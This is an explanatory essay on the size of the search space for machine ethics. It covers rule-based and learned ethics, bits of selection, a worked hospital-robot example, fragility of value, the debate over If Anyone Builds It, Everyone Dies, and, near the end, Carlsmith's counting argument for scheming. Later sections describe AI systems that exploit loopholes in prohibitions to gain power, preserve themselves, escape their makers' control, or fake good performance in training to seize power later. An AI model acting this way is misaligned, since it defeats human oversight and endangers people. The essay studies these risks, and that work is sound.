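# How large is the search space for machine ethics?

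## What does it mean to search for ethical behaviour?

Machine ethics is a field on the border of computer science and moral philosophy that aims to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguished it from computer ethics, which is concerned with what people do with computers rather than what the machines themselves do. They opened with a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone steers it onto a branch where it will kill one, and asked what a driverless train should do in that position. They set aside whether a machine could ever be a genuine moral agent and saw the engineering task as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents. This task was awkward because engineers are good at building to a specification, and nobody has a specification for moral behaviour.

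Any reasonably complex machine can behave in an enormous number of ways, and its makers must find one that is acceptable. Some authors hold that acceptable behaviours are so rare that programming or training a machine to be ethical does little better than generating behaviour at random. Others answer that nobody searches at random, that a great many behaviours are acceptable, or that ethics has enough structure for a machine to learn it from few examples. They disagree partly because they use the same words to count different things, so it helps to settle what is being counted before weighing the arguments.

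### Rules and examples

*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) is the source of the field's most widely used classification of methods, which divides them into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. In top-down approaches, people write rules or a whole ethical theory into the machine, which then applies them. Wallach's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* gives as examples the Ten Commandments, the utilitarian maxim and Isaac Asimov's Three Laws for fictional robots. In bottom-up approaches, the machine learns without written rules, either by trying out actions and receiving rewards for praiseworthy ones or by studying cases that people have already judged. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites Delphi, a system that learned from 1.7 million annotations to predict people's moral verdicts on everyday acts.

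Writing rules and learning from examples tend to fail in different ways. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 48 ethical machines and noted that a strict rule needs an amendment for every exception, until it becomes extremely long. Rules can also conflict, and the programmer must think of all the relevant ones in advance. Even choosing which rules to write is difficult, because no ethical theory is widely accepted (*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, 2025). A machine that learns from examples doesn't need a programmer to formulate its rules, but it may learn the wrong ones or fail in cases unlike any it has encountered. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) discusses a deeper worry some philosophers have about learning, which is that examples show what people do or think, and no number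 of such facts can establish what anyone ought to do.

Most people who have worked on the problem for long seem to want some mix of bottom-up and top-down approaches. Allen (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, described moral agency itself as a mixture of the two kinds of process, often running over different time scales. In this account, duties, consequences and dispositions are all relevant, and none is supreme.

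### Why both routes are searches

Here, a *behaviour*, or *policy*, assigns an action to every situation that a machine may meet. It is like a table with a row for each situation and an action in each row. Wallach observes that designers of simple applications can foresee all the situations and program a response to each. This amounts to filling in the table by hand. For more ambitious applications, designers need a method that fills in rows for situations they have not considered.

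A rule such as "Never enter an occupied operating theatre" narrows the search by eliminating every table in which the robot enters one. Allen and colleagues describe the engineer's view that making a moral robot would be a matter of finding the right constraints and the right formulas for resolving conflicts among them. Examples also narrow the search, because a learner that has seen a thousand judged cases can discard the tables that disagree with the judgments. It then has to choose among those that remain.

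*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) gives a general form of this idea for machine learning. A search problem has a *search space*, which is the set of candidates; a *target set*, which is the candidates worth finding; and an *information resource*, such as training data, which is the only source of knowledge about where the targets are. The search algorithm assigns a probability to every candidate, draws one, evaluates it using the information resource, records the result, and revises the probabilities for the next draw. When the problem is learning to sort items into two classes, the candidates are all the possible ways of sorting them, the targets might be those with an error rate below 10 per cent on a test, and the training examples are the information resource.

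For machine ethics, the target set is the *acceptable set*, meaning the candidates that meet a stated ethical standard. Different standards give very different sets. A standard that forbids only assault and theft permits nearly every act. *Objective consequentialism* counts an act as wrong if some alternative would actually have had better consequences. *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism* argues that people almost never act rightly by this standard, since there is almost certainly something better they could have done.

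"Search" here means only that there are many candidates and that some process ends with one of them. A programmer who writes a rule does not go through tables one by one, and no computer could store them all. Brown and Ventura (2022) intend a more literal search. They imagine algorithms that creatively explore the space of possible ethical systems, under constraints that exclude the horrifying ones.

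### Four different spaces

Writers on the subject count at least four kinds of thing as candidates, and often switch from one to another without saying so. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI*, an essay critical of inferences from the size of search spaces, has examples of all four.

*Behaviours* are the tables just described. Gyges reports a claim by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and co-authors that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. That is the number of rows in a table. The number of behaviours is the number of ways to fill in those rows, which would be 2 raised to the power 10^270 with only two possible replies in each situation. The two numbers are easy to confuse, and the essay itself switches from "situations" to "behaviors" within a paragraph.

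*Goals* are what a machine tries to bring about. Theorists often represent a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a numerical score. Gyges quotes a passage that warns of a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function. Goals and behaviours do not correspond one to one. A robot that aims to keep patients safe and one that aims to please the head nurse may do exactly the same things for years. Two robots with the same goal will act differently if they hold different beliefs.

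*Programs* are the instructions that produce behaviour. Many programs produce the same behaviour, if only because a programmer can always add an instruction that has no effect. Another passage in the essay concerns the roughly 2 to the trillionth power minds that can be specified in a trillion bits. The claim that most of them would be unfriendly to humans depends on this kind of count.

*Network weights* are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. The space of possible weights also contains massive duplication, because exchanging two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 100 units allows about 10^158 such rearrangements. According to Gyges, drawing a mind at random from this space would in practice mean setting up a very large network and never training it, which yields nothing or white noise.

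The share of acceptable candidates in one space is therefore a poor guide to the share in another. Suppose a toy machine has four possible behaviours, of which one is acceptable, so the share among behaviours is 25 per cent. If ten programs can run on the machine and seven of them produce the acceptable behaviour, the share among programs is 70 per cent, even though the machine and the moral standard are the same.

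### The monkey at the typewriter

*Random generation* means drawing candidates from a fixed probability distribution with no feedback between draws. A familiar example is a monkey that hits typewriter keys at random and, given unlimited time, types the works of Shakespeare. In *Infinity in computable probability*, McKubre-Jordens and Wilson (2020) consider a simpler case, in which a monkey with 64 keys has to type "banana". Each of the six keystrokes has a one in 64 chance of being right, so an attempt succeeds with probability (1/64)^6, or one in 68,719,476,736.

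The monkey learns nothing from its failures. An attempt that comes out as "banano" does not make "banana" any likelier next time, and this is what distinguishes random generation from a guided search, in which near misses can help. It also makes the average waiting time easy to calculate. Let *p* be the share of acceptable candidates, when every candidate is equally likely, and let *E* be the expected number of draws up to and including the first success. One draw always takes place. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the searcher is then exactly where it began, with *E* draws still to expect. So

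*E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

If one candidate in a thousand is acceptable, the searcher needs a thousand draws on average to find one. At one attempt a second, the monkey needs about 2,200 years on average to type "banana". The chance of at least one success in *m* draws is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*, where *p* is the chance of success on each draw. For the monkey, this reaches one half after roughly 1,500 years.

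All of this assumes that the monkey favours no key. The probability distribution over candidates before any evidence or selection is the *prior*, and changing it can change the answer a great deal. McKubre-Jordens and Wilson remark that a monkey with a liking for the letter "a" would have a much better chance. If it hits "a" half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 63 keys, its chance of typing "banana" is about one in 16 million, some 4,300 times higher than before, with the same keyboard and target. Where candidates are not equally likely, *p* has to be the total probability of the acceptable ones, and a claim that acceptable behaviour is rare is incomplete without a stated prior.

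The numbers soon become unmanageable, so it helps to count in *bits of selection*, defined as minus the base-2 logarithm of the acceptable share of candidates. Each bit halves the number of candidates left. One candidate in two is 1 bit, one in 1,024 is 10 bits, and "banana" is 36 bits for the monkey that types every key equally often and 24 for the one that types "a" more often. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of this kind in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It divides the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by the number of all possible outcomes, then converts the fraction into bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of someone who obtains the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the achievement is worth 2 bits. Montañez uses the same logarithm to measure the difficulty of locating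 a target without side-information.

Hardly anyone proposes building a robot by random generation. Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) say in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* that, for search problems in general, the targets tend to be too small for uniform random sampling to be a plausible strategy. Random sampling serves as a baseline, and the disputed claim is that real methods of programming and training hardly improve on it.

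### A machine with a thousand situations

A hypothetical courier robot in a hospital can meet exactly 1,000 situations. In each, it can drive on, wait, turn back, or call a member of staff. One of these four actions is morally forbidden and the other three are permissible, but the forbidden action varies with the situation. Driving on is wrong when a patient lies across the corridor, and waiting is wrong when the robot is blocking a fire door. The standard is faultlessness, meaning that a behaviour is acceptable only if it avoids the forbidden action in all 1,000 situations.

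With one situation there are 4 behaviours, of which 3 are acceptable. Each additional situation multiplies the number of behaviours by 4 and the number of acceptable ones by 3, so two situations give 16 behaviours, of which 9 are acceptable.

| Situations | Behaviours | Faultless behaviours | Share | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 59,049 | 5.6% | 4.2 |
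| 100 | about 10^60 | about 10^48 | about 3 × 10^−13 | 41.5 |
| 1,000 | about 10^602 | about 10^477 | about 10^−125 | 415 |

Acceptable behaviours can be astronomically numerous and still be an astronomically small proportion of all behaviours, as the last row shows. It has 3^1000 faultless behaviours, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Yet if every behaviour were equally likely, a random generator would need about 10^125 draws on average to hit a faultless one. A computer drawing a billion behaviours a second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10^27 draws by now.

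Fully ethical behaviour is rare because the probabilities multiply across situations. A robot that picks its actions at random does something permissible three times out of four, but over the table's thousand situations it can expect about 250 wrong actions. To make none, it would have to pick a permissible action a thousand times in a row.

If the robot can recognise the forbidden action, a single rule, "never take the forbidden action", is enough to specify all 10^477 members of the acceptable set. The robot can choose freely among the three remaining actions. This one rule provides all 415 bits of selection. A thousand more situations would double the number of bits, but the rule would stay the same length.

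The condition about recognition matters most here. Allen and colleagues contrast a specific constraint, "Obey posted speed limits", with an abstract one, "Never cause harm to a human being". A machine can check the speed limit with a camera and a speedometer. To apply the other rule, it must predict how its actions will affect people and identify which effects count as harm. The rule is short, but the machine must contain everything needed to do this. So the example shows that a tiny share does not by itself make the search hopeless, but the search may still be hard for ethics, depending on what it takes to tell which actions are forbidden.

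### What "size" can mean

When people say the search space for machine ethics is large, they may mean any of three quantities, and the hospital robot example is enough to tell them apart.

One measure of the search is the share of candidates that are acceptable, expressed in bits of selection. For the robot, this is 415 bits, assuming a uniform prior over behaviours and a faultless standard of acceptability.

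Another measure is the length of a description that picks out the acceptable candidates. If driving on were the forbidden action in all 1,000 situations, the description would need only three words: "never drive on". If the forbidden actions followed no pattern, the description would have to list them all, which would take 2,000 bits, because naming one of four actions takes two bits. The share of acceptable behaviours is 10^−125 in both cases, so it does not determine the length of the description.

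The remaining quantity is the work needed to find an acceptable candidate. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader named Toby compared two tasks that each call for 10 million bits of output. The first requires that no two consecutive bits differ. Only two outputs qualify, all ones and all zeros, so the task demands 9,999,999 bits of selection, yet a few lines of code can do it instantly. The second requires a music file that sounds like a nice song. Vastly more outputs qualify, but the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because the person looking at it has already thought of the short program, without noticing the effort. For a searcher that tried outputs at random and learned only whether each one passed, the first task would be harder. Both have a point, because the work depends on the searcher and its method as well as on the target.

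An ethical principle that is short to state can still take a lot of computation to follow. The utilitarian maxim is to do whatever brings the greatest good to the greatest number. Wallach points out that a computer following it would need extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of actions, and would have to do a tremendous amount of calculation. Allen and colleagues suspect that some central ethical principles are not effectively computable at all, because the consequences of any action are essentially unlimited.

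## How large is the set of acceptable behaviours?

The hospital robot needed 415 bits of selection because its standard ruled out one action in four and allowed no lapses. Both conditions were assumptions. Moral theories differ in how much they rule out, and people differ in how many lapses they tolerate, so the acceptable set for the same robot in the same hospital can range from a single behaviour to nearly all of them.

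### The best action, or any permissible one

Objective consequentialism is a *maximising* standard, under which only the best action is acceptable. If a single one of the robot's four actions is best in each of its 1,000 situations, exactly one behaviour out of 10^602 is acceptable, and picking it out takes 2,000 bits. Even if two actions tie for best in ten of the situations, only 1,024 behaviours are acceptable, and narrowing the search to them takes 1,990 bits.

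Ordinary morality consists largely of *constraints*, which forbid kinds of action such as lying and assault, and *permissions*, which leave people free to choose among the rest. The robot's original standard had this structure.

A more realistic robot would have more options, which would widen the gap between the two standards. "Drive on", for example, covers many speeds and paths. If engineers split the four actions into 1,000 finer ones and a quarter of those are still forbidden, the permissive standard still comes to 415 bits, because three quarters of the options pass. The maximising standard rises to almost 10,000 bits, because only the single best of the 1,000 options passes each time.

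Consequentialists who find this too severe can *satisfice*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough. If the two best actions in every situation are good enough, about 10^301 behaviours are acceptable, and the information needed to narrow the search to them falls to 1,000 bits. The usual objection is that satisficing lets an agent choose a worse outcome even when a better one would require no sacrifice. It is also hard to justify any particular threshold for "good enough", and the size of the set depends entirely on that threshold.

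Constraints and permissions also leave room for *supererogatory* acts, which are good to do but not required. When the robot passes a visitor who looks lost, it may drive on with its medicines, though calling a member of staff would be kinder. A maximiser would count driving on as wrong because calling is better, whereas the permissive view accepts both. An engineer who wants the robot to be kind as well as inoffensive is therefore looking for a smaller set of behaviours than the permissible ones.

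Constraints can turn back into maximisation if the programmer states them carelessly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), uses lying as an example. An agent with a prohibition on lying refrains from any action that involves a lie, even if refraining now will predictably lead it to tell five lies later. An agent that wants as few lies as possible would tell one now to prevent the five. Because it is minimising a quantity, only its very best options will do, so the acceptable set is small again.

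### What the rules don't mention

No list of rules covers every case, so a moral code needs a default for the rest. Two possible defaults are *natural liberty*, under which whatever is not prohibited is permitted, and *residual prohibition*, under which whatever is not permitted is prohibited. In experiments by the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Gerald Gaus, people who had learned a set of prohibitions tended to assume natural liberty, and people who had learned a set of permissions tended to assume residual prohibition. Most criminal law works by natural liberty. The sale of new medicines works by residual prohibition, since a drug company may not sell one until a regulator approves it.

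The choice of default can matter more than the rules. If the robot's programmers write rules for only 100 of its 1,000 situations, each forbidding one action, then under natural liberty all four actions are open in the other 900, and the whole code comes to 41.5 bits. Under residual prohibition, the robot would have no permissible action in those 900 situations, since even standing still is an action, so the programmers must permit something. If they permit only waiting, the code comes to about 1,842 bits.

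Neither set is what the hospital wanted. Natural liberty permits behaviours that do harm in ways nobody thought to write down. Residual prohibition excludes an immense number of harmless behaviours, so the robot stands still in nine situations out of ten, even when it is blocking a fire door.

### How many wrongs are too many

No human is faultless, and a hospital might reasonably accept a robot that sometimes gets things wrong. A behaviour drawn at random contains 250 forbidden actions on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, so nearly all random behaviours contain between 200 and 300. The table shows how the set of acceptable behaviours grows as the hospital becomes more lenient.

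| Forbidden actions tolerated | Share of random behaviours that pass | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10^−125 | 415 |
| 100 | about 2 × 10^−33 | 109 |
| 200 | about 1 in 9,000 | 13 |
| 225 | 3.6% | 4.8 |
| 250 | 52% | 1.0 |
| 300 | all but about 1 in 7,000 | almost 0 |

With a tolerance of 300, a random generator would almost certainly succeed on its first attempt. With a tolerance of 200 it would need about 9,000 attempts, and with a tolerance of 100 it would never finish. Anyone who claims that acceptable behaviour is rare or common therefore has to give both the tolerance and the moral standard.

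A hospital that tolerated 300 wrongs would barely have a standard, and counting wrongs is a crude way to be lenient because some are much worse than others. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 situations are matters of life and death, and that the hospital accepts no forbidden action in those and any number elsewhere. About one random behaviour in 315 passes, which corresponds to 8.3 bits of selection. A rule that allows 100 lapses anywhere requires 109 bits, yet a robot could meet it while getting all 20 life-and-death cases wrong. Being strict about a few grave matters requires much less selection and protects patients better.

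Carlsmith argues for a related kind of leniency. A system that recognises cats in photographs may be reliable enough to use even though researchers can construct pictures that fool it. He thinks an AI's motives could likewise be strange without being dangerous, provided they lead to safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. Rows of the table that never come up in practice would then not count. This is a reasonable way to shrink the problem, but it requires somebody to know which rows will come up, and Carlsmith grants that strange motives make it harder to predict what a machine will do in a new case.

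### Whose approval counts

Suppose the hospital's committee has two ethicists, who each forbid a different action in every situation. If both must approve of everything the robot does, two actions remain in each situation, and the information needed to narrow all possible behaviours down to the acceptable ones rises from 415 bits under a single standard to 1,000. If four ethicists each forbid a different action, no action is left and the set of acceptable behaviours is empty.

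The committee could instead accept any behaviour that fully satisfies at least one of its two members. That nearly doubles the number of acceptable behaviours, but saves only about one bit. If the committee applies the same leniency case by case, the robot may take any action that at least one ethicist allows. Every action is allowed by at least one of them, so every behaviour passes. The robot could then offend each ethicist hundreds of times without ever doing anything that both condemn. Accepting any reasonable view can therefore relax the standard very little or remove it entirely, depending on whether the robot has to stick to one view.

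Somebody also has to decide which views are reasonable. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that humanity includes sociopaths and sadists, so "human preferences" is a doubtful target for a machine. They also consider the result of a fair procedure such as a referendum, a moral standard such as benefiting all sentient beings, and whatever the true moral theory endorses. They suggest that the right target depends on what the machine can affect. A personal assistant that can significantly affect only its owner may be fine following its owner's preferences, but a system able to shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's whims. In the terms used here, a machine that affects more people needs more people's approval, so its set of acceptable behaviours is smaller.

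Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach. In a *moral parliament*, imaginary delegates represent rival moral views and decide what to do by voting or bargaining. This avoids the empty set that unanimity can produce, because a delegate can concede an issue that is minor on its view in exchange for support on a serious one. The size of the resulting set depends on the voting rules. Under simple majority voting, for example, three delegates who each object to a different action would block none of them.

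Human moral views might also be wrong as a whole. Evolutionary debunking arguments, the main subject of Dale and Saad's paper, cast doubt on human values because they evolved through natural selection, which favours reproduction and not moral insight. Dale and Saad distinguish a mild version of this doubt from a severe one. In the mild version, human moral concepts only approximate the truth, and a machine that followed them would not be exactly right but would stay within tolerable bounds. In the severe version, human values are badly mistaken, and a machine that met every human standard would cause a moral catastrophe. The two cases again differ in whether the error is tolerable, but here nobody can measure the error.

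### Is value fragile?

Counting forbidden actions one by one treats each mistake as a separate loss. Yudkowsky's thesis that human value is *fragile* is instead about what happens when a very powerful machine pursues a goal that is almost right. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of human qualities and says that losing just one would lose most of the expected value of the future. It also says that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these few qualities, which suggests a target somewhat wider than an exact copy of human values.

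How much is lost when one component of value is missing depends on how the components combine. If the value of a future were the sum of twenty equal components, losing one would reduce it by 5 per cent, whereas if it were their product, losing one would reduce it to zero. Yudkowsky's thesis requires something closer to the product, and the boredom example makes that plausible for at least some components. Some critics have long complained that he exaggerates how bad near misses would be, and that a machine that got human values 95 per cent right would be a fine achievement. Both sides could be correct about different cases, because "95 per cent right" has no clear meaning unless the missing 5 per cent is specified.

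New information tends to be useful, so any intelligent agent has a reason to seek variety while it has something useful left to learn. Another objection is therefore that boredom may not need to be built in separately. But Yudkowsky's imagined mind settles on its one experience after it has stopped expecting to find a better one, and by then it has no practical reason to change.

Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, has made two replies. One is that people differ in what they value, and would probably still differ after long reflection, so "human values" covers a region rather than a single point. If a machine's values fell inside that region, a future under its control would be no worse, in expectation, than one under the control of some other human being. Someone who believes that value is fragile can answer that the thesis also applies between people, so that one person's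 ideal future would be nearly worthless to another. Carlsmith regards the extent to which this is true as an open question. The answer is consistent but hard to believe, and anyone who rejects it accepts that a future shaped by somewhat different values could still be worth a good deal.

Her other reply is that learned systems already learn very small targets. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^24,000 possible versions, nearly all of which look like static. Human faces are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, since a face without a nose is badly wrong. Yet image generators trained on photographs produce convincing faces and don't tend to leave out the nose. They learned the important components of a face together, even though faces make up a tiny share of possible images.

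Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, answered that he would be impressed when the image a system rates as the *most* face-like possible still looks human. A face generator produces typical examples of what it has learned, but searching for the image with the highest possible score produces, with many image recognisers, patterns that no person would call a face. Grace's defenders reply that nobody has to run that search to get good faces. Her example does show that learning can find a small set. Whether this helps with a powerful machine depends on whether the machine would behave like the generator or like the search.

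### When a small error becomes a large one

A toy calculation shows the effect of the extra search. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure and variety, and the true value of a future is the square root of pleasure times variety. An even split is best and scores 50. A machine that starts from the even split, with a goal that includes pleasure but omits variety, moves as many units as it can from variety to pleasure.

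| Units the machine can move | Pleasure | Variety | True value, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 98% |
| 20 | 70 | 30 | 92% |
| 40 | 90 | 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The machine's goal contains the same error in every row, but a weak machine does almost no damage and one that can move everything destroys all the existing value.

The kind of error also matters. Suppose a machine valued both goods but gave pleasure a weight of 60 per cent and variety 40. It would divide the resources 60 to 40 however powerful it became, and only 2 per cent of the value would be lost. Omitting a good would ruin the future, because the machine would have no reason to keep any of that good once the resources had another use. Grace's first reply is therefore most convincing about people who value the same things in different proportions, and Yudkowsky's thesis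 about a machine that lacks a value altogether.

Carlsmith accepts fragility only for machines that pursue long-term outcomes of their own as hard as they can. Their goals would have to be exactly right, and he doubts that current methods can make them so. But he doesn't think anyone should be building such machines. He would rather have AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people or seize power. He thinks this approach tolerates much more error, because a machine can refuse those kinds of action without sharing humanity's vision of the future. His distinction parallels the one between maximising and constraints, and the set of acceptable behaviours is large for machines that work under constraints.

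That large set brings a danger known as the *nearest unblocked neighbour*. A machine that pursues some outcome hard while obeying a list of prohibitions will look for the action nearest to the forbidden one that isn't on the list. If it may not lie, it may find a way to take power without lying. Under natural liberty the list leaves an enormous number of behaviours open, but that doesn't make the machine safe if it has a reason to pick the worst of them. Carlsmith takes this danger seriously, and adds that it is greatest when a machine has many easy routes to power and smaller when people have closed most of those routes by other means. He still regards it as extremely dangerous to rely on the refusals of machines that are smarter than people and have alien motives.

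### The dispute over a narrow target

These questions arose together in the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares. *IABIED Book Review* summarises the book as claiming that creating superintelligent AI in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction. In his review, the philosopher Will MacAskill criticised what he called the classic argument for expecting disaster. As he describes it, good goals are a "narrow target", a tiny part of the space of possible goals, and nearly all other goals would give a machine reasons to preserve itself and gain power. MacAskill objected that we can infer little about which goals a machine is likely to have from what most possible goals are like. Similarly, most of the directions in which someone can fire a gun miss the target, but that is little evidence about whether a person who is aiming will hit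 it.

Defenders of the book largely granted the point and turned to other arguments. One agreed that the size of the space proves nothing by itself, but said the other half of the case is developers' poor aim. Another extended the metaphor, comparing developers to someone firing a musket at a target beyond the Moon, who will almost certainly miss. On this view, developers would have to either write down human values exactly, which philosophers have not managed in millennia, or train a machine to work out what people value and act on it, for which no AI company has a suitable training method. A third complained that MacAskill had misdescribed the book, whose case also rests on the unpredictable link between what developers train for and the goals a machine ends up with.

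The musket analogy is less conclusive than it seems because it assumes that the target is small. Perfect values would be a very small target. But MacAskill distinguished an imperfectly aligned machine from one that would disempower humanity, and one researcher who had treated the two as the same changed his mind. He now thinks that a machine that is nearly *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down, might leave humanity in control even when it had the chance to take over. The set of machines that would leave humanity in control is larger than the set with perfect values, though nobody has measured either.

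In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill called the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high" and gave a range of 1 to 40 per cent as an example. He wasn't claiming that the target is easy to hit, but he asked how anyone could be confident that all the work people might do on the problem, including with the help of AI, would be insufficient.

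A commenter on *Fragility of Value vs LLMs* argues that a machine whose goal is to do whatever humans want has a reason to find out more precisely what that is. Its values would then move towards human values, so developers would only have to start it close enough. The commenter adds that the first guess must be good enough that the machine doesn't kill everyone while it is still learning, and that the machine must already understand that people want it to be honest and willing to be shut down. Developers would need to get those few things right at the start, but much of the rest could start out approximate.

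## Is building an ethical machine like drawing a mind at random?

The idea that good machines are rare among possible machines draws heavily on a diagram in Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). The diagram shows all human minds as a tiny dot. An ellipse around the dot contains smarter beings that humans would still recognise as people, a wider region contains whatever those beings might grow into, and a sphere around them all contains minds in general. Yudkowsky thought two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. Asking what "AIs" will do is therefore a trick question, because the word covers nearly everything in the sphere outside the dot.

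Yudkowsky then considered only minds with specifications of a trillion bits or fewer, of which there are about 2 to the trillionth power. A claim that all of them do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has that many chances to be true. He advised against saying that all minds do something or that none do.

This was a warning against generalising. Neither it nor the size of the space implies any particular probability of disaster. A space that large can contain friendly and murderous minds in any proportion. Even if only one mind in 10^100 were friendly to humans, the number of friendly minds would be about 301 billion digits long.

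### From a map to a lottery

To get a forecast from a map of possible minds, someone has to imagine drawing a mind from it at random. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building OpenCog, a general AI system, often heard people around the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked, reason this way. Kaj Sotala's *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* quotes a 2012 dialogue in which Goertzel recalled that Anna Salamon of the institute had given him the usual argument that a mind picked at random from "mind space" has effectively no chance of being friendly.

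Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, had already tried to write down the reasoning behind the institute's fears, since he could find no clear statement of it. He listed four claims:

1. A random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly.
2. Human value is fragile, so a roughly human-like value system may not be good enough.
3. An AI that reaches a certain level of intelligence is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people can't stop it, which he called a "hard takeoff".
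4. A hard takeoff will probably end badly unless it starts from a machine with a provably friendly design.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, although he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some empathy. He was much more doubtful about the other three claims. He also complained that showing that something frightening is possible is very different from showing that it is likely.

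By 2012 he was replying more bluntly that random minds were irrelevant because nobody was proposing to build one. He and others wanted to give a machine a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care and bring it into society.

That answers the argument as Salamon reportedly put it, but a design process can be far from random and still leave something to chance. Suppose the hospital robot's engineers choose a permissible action in 900 of its 1,000 situations, and in the other 100 the robot does whatever its software happens to produce. The engineers have supplied about 374 of the 415 bits of selection that a faultless robot needs, but the robot has only about a 3 in 10 trillion chance of being faultless. Its chances would be much better if it could apply what it learned from the 900 situations to the other 100, so a lot depends on how machines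 generalize.

Another problem with the lottery analogy is that a computer program picked at random would almost never be a mind. A software developer who commented on Sotala's draft pointed out that such a program nearly always crashes. If you exclude the programs that crash, you mostly get trivial infinite loops, and if you exclude those, you get loops that count. A mind that could take over the world would be rarer still, because it would have to improve itself without wrecking itself.

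The developer then argued, half in earnest, that the simplest goal system able to pass these tests might be a broad aversion to harm that protected all living things. Such a machine might sink a whaling ship with its crew but would otherwise do little damage. Another commenter found this far-fetched. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, since it can't pursue the goal once it is gone, but nothing similar gives it a reason to preserve everybody else. The second commenter has the better argument. But both ended up arguing about what would pass a particular filter, since counting all possible minds couldn't help either of them.

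Gyges maintains that the institute never really stopped thinking in terms of a random draw, and cites a later statement that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges argues that "vanishingly unlikely" makes sense only if the writer is comparing the sizes of two sets, because nobody would describe the chance of researchers making a mistake that way. A defender could say that the phrase expresses a very low opinion of existing training methods, but that opinion would need evidence about the methods themselves, which the number of possible minds doesn't provide.

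### Sotala's argument without the lottery

Sotala, who was then working for the institute, conceded that Goertzel's complaint was valid. He set out to show that a machine would probably be unfriendly even if people designed it to be friendly and raised it exactly as Goertzel wished.

Sotala assumes that the machine will eventually be beyond its makers' control. By then it may well understand what they wanted, but this won't help unless that understanding guides its actions in the right way. So the makers need a way to define both their intentions and the concepts that make up those intentions. For example, an instruction to keep patients safe will work only if the machine has the right idea of what a patient is and what safety is.

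Sotala's other premises explain why he expects those ideas to go wrong. The machine may exploit any difference between its version of a concept and the human version, probably with catastrophic results. Everyday concepts are complicated, and most have no fully satisfactory definition. A machine without human inductive biases, the tendencies that make people prefer some interpretations to others, would most likely mislearn the concepts even if it seemed to have learned them. Its makers couldn't check, because its concepts would be opaque to them. Sotala thought even a machine with most of its concepts right might destroy humanity if its concept of time was slightly off.

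This version counts only the concepts that a well-taught machine could still have, instead of drawing at random from all possible minds. Common-sense concepts have "many degrees of freedom", so a great many possible concepts fit everything people say and do, and only a few of them are close to the human one. This is an improvement because it takes the designers' efforts into account before counting.

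The argument depends mostly on two of its premises. The premise about exploiting small differences is a form of the thesis that value is fragile, and it is most plausible for a machine that pushes some outcome to an extreme. The premise about mislearning is a prediction about how machines learn, and Sotala's outline includes no experiments to support it. One reader objected that Google Maps takes people to the McDonald's they meant without any trouble over concepts. Another replied that a human travel agent would do much better. We can't learn much about ethics from either example, but both are relevant because they concern what trained or programmed systems do with human instructions.

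The first reader also asked why a machine clever enough to be dangerous would misread an order such as "Make people happy". Sotala answered that a machine doesn't interpret its programming, because the machine is its programming. Similarly, people who learn why evolution made them hungry still get hungry.

### Counting what survives training

The most careful modern version is in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines a *schemer* as an AI that performs well in training because it expects this to help it, or other AIs, get power later. He assumes that the AI makes plans in pursuit of goals, and he focuses mainly on AIs that know they are in training. Under his assumptions, he puts the chance that training produces a schemer at roughly 25 per cent, a figure he says is based on intuition.

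His example is a model whose trainers reward it for collecting gold coins during an *episode*, the stretch of time over which training pushes it to get results. Carlsmith sets out the counting argument roughly like this:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. It must want gold coins in the episode, or the reward itself, or something that goes very closely with gold coins.
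2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any goal that extends beyond the episode. It may want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, and in each case it collects the coins so as to be in a position to get what it wants later.
3. So more of the possible models that earn high reward are schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, then, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

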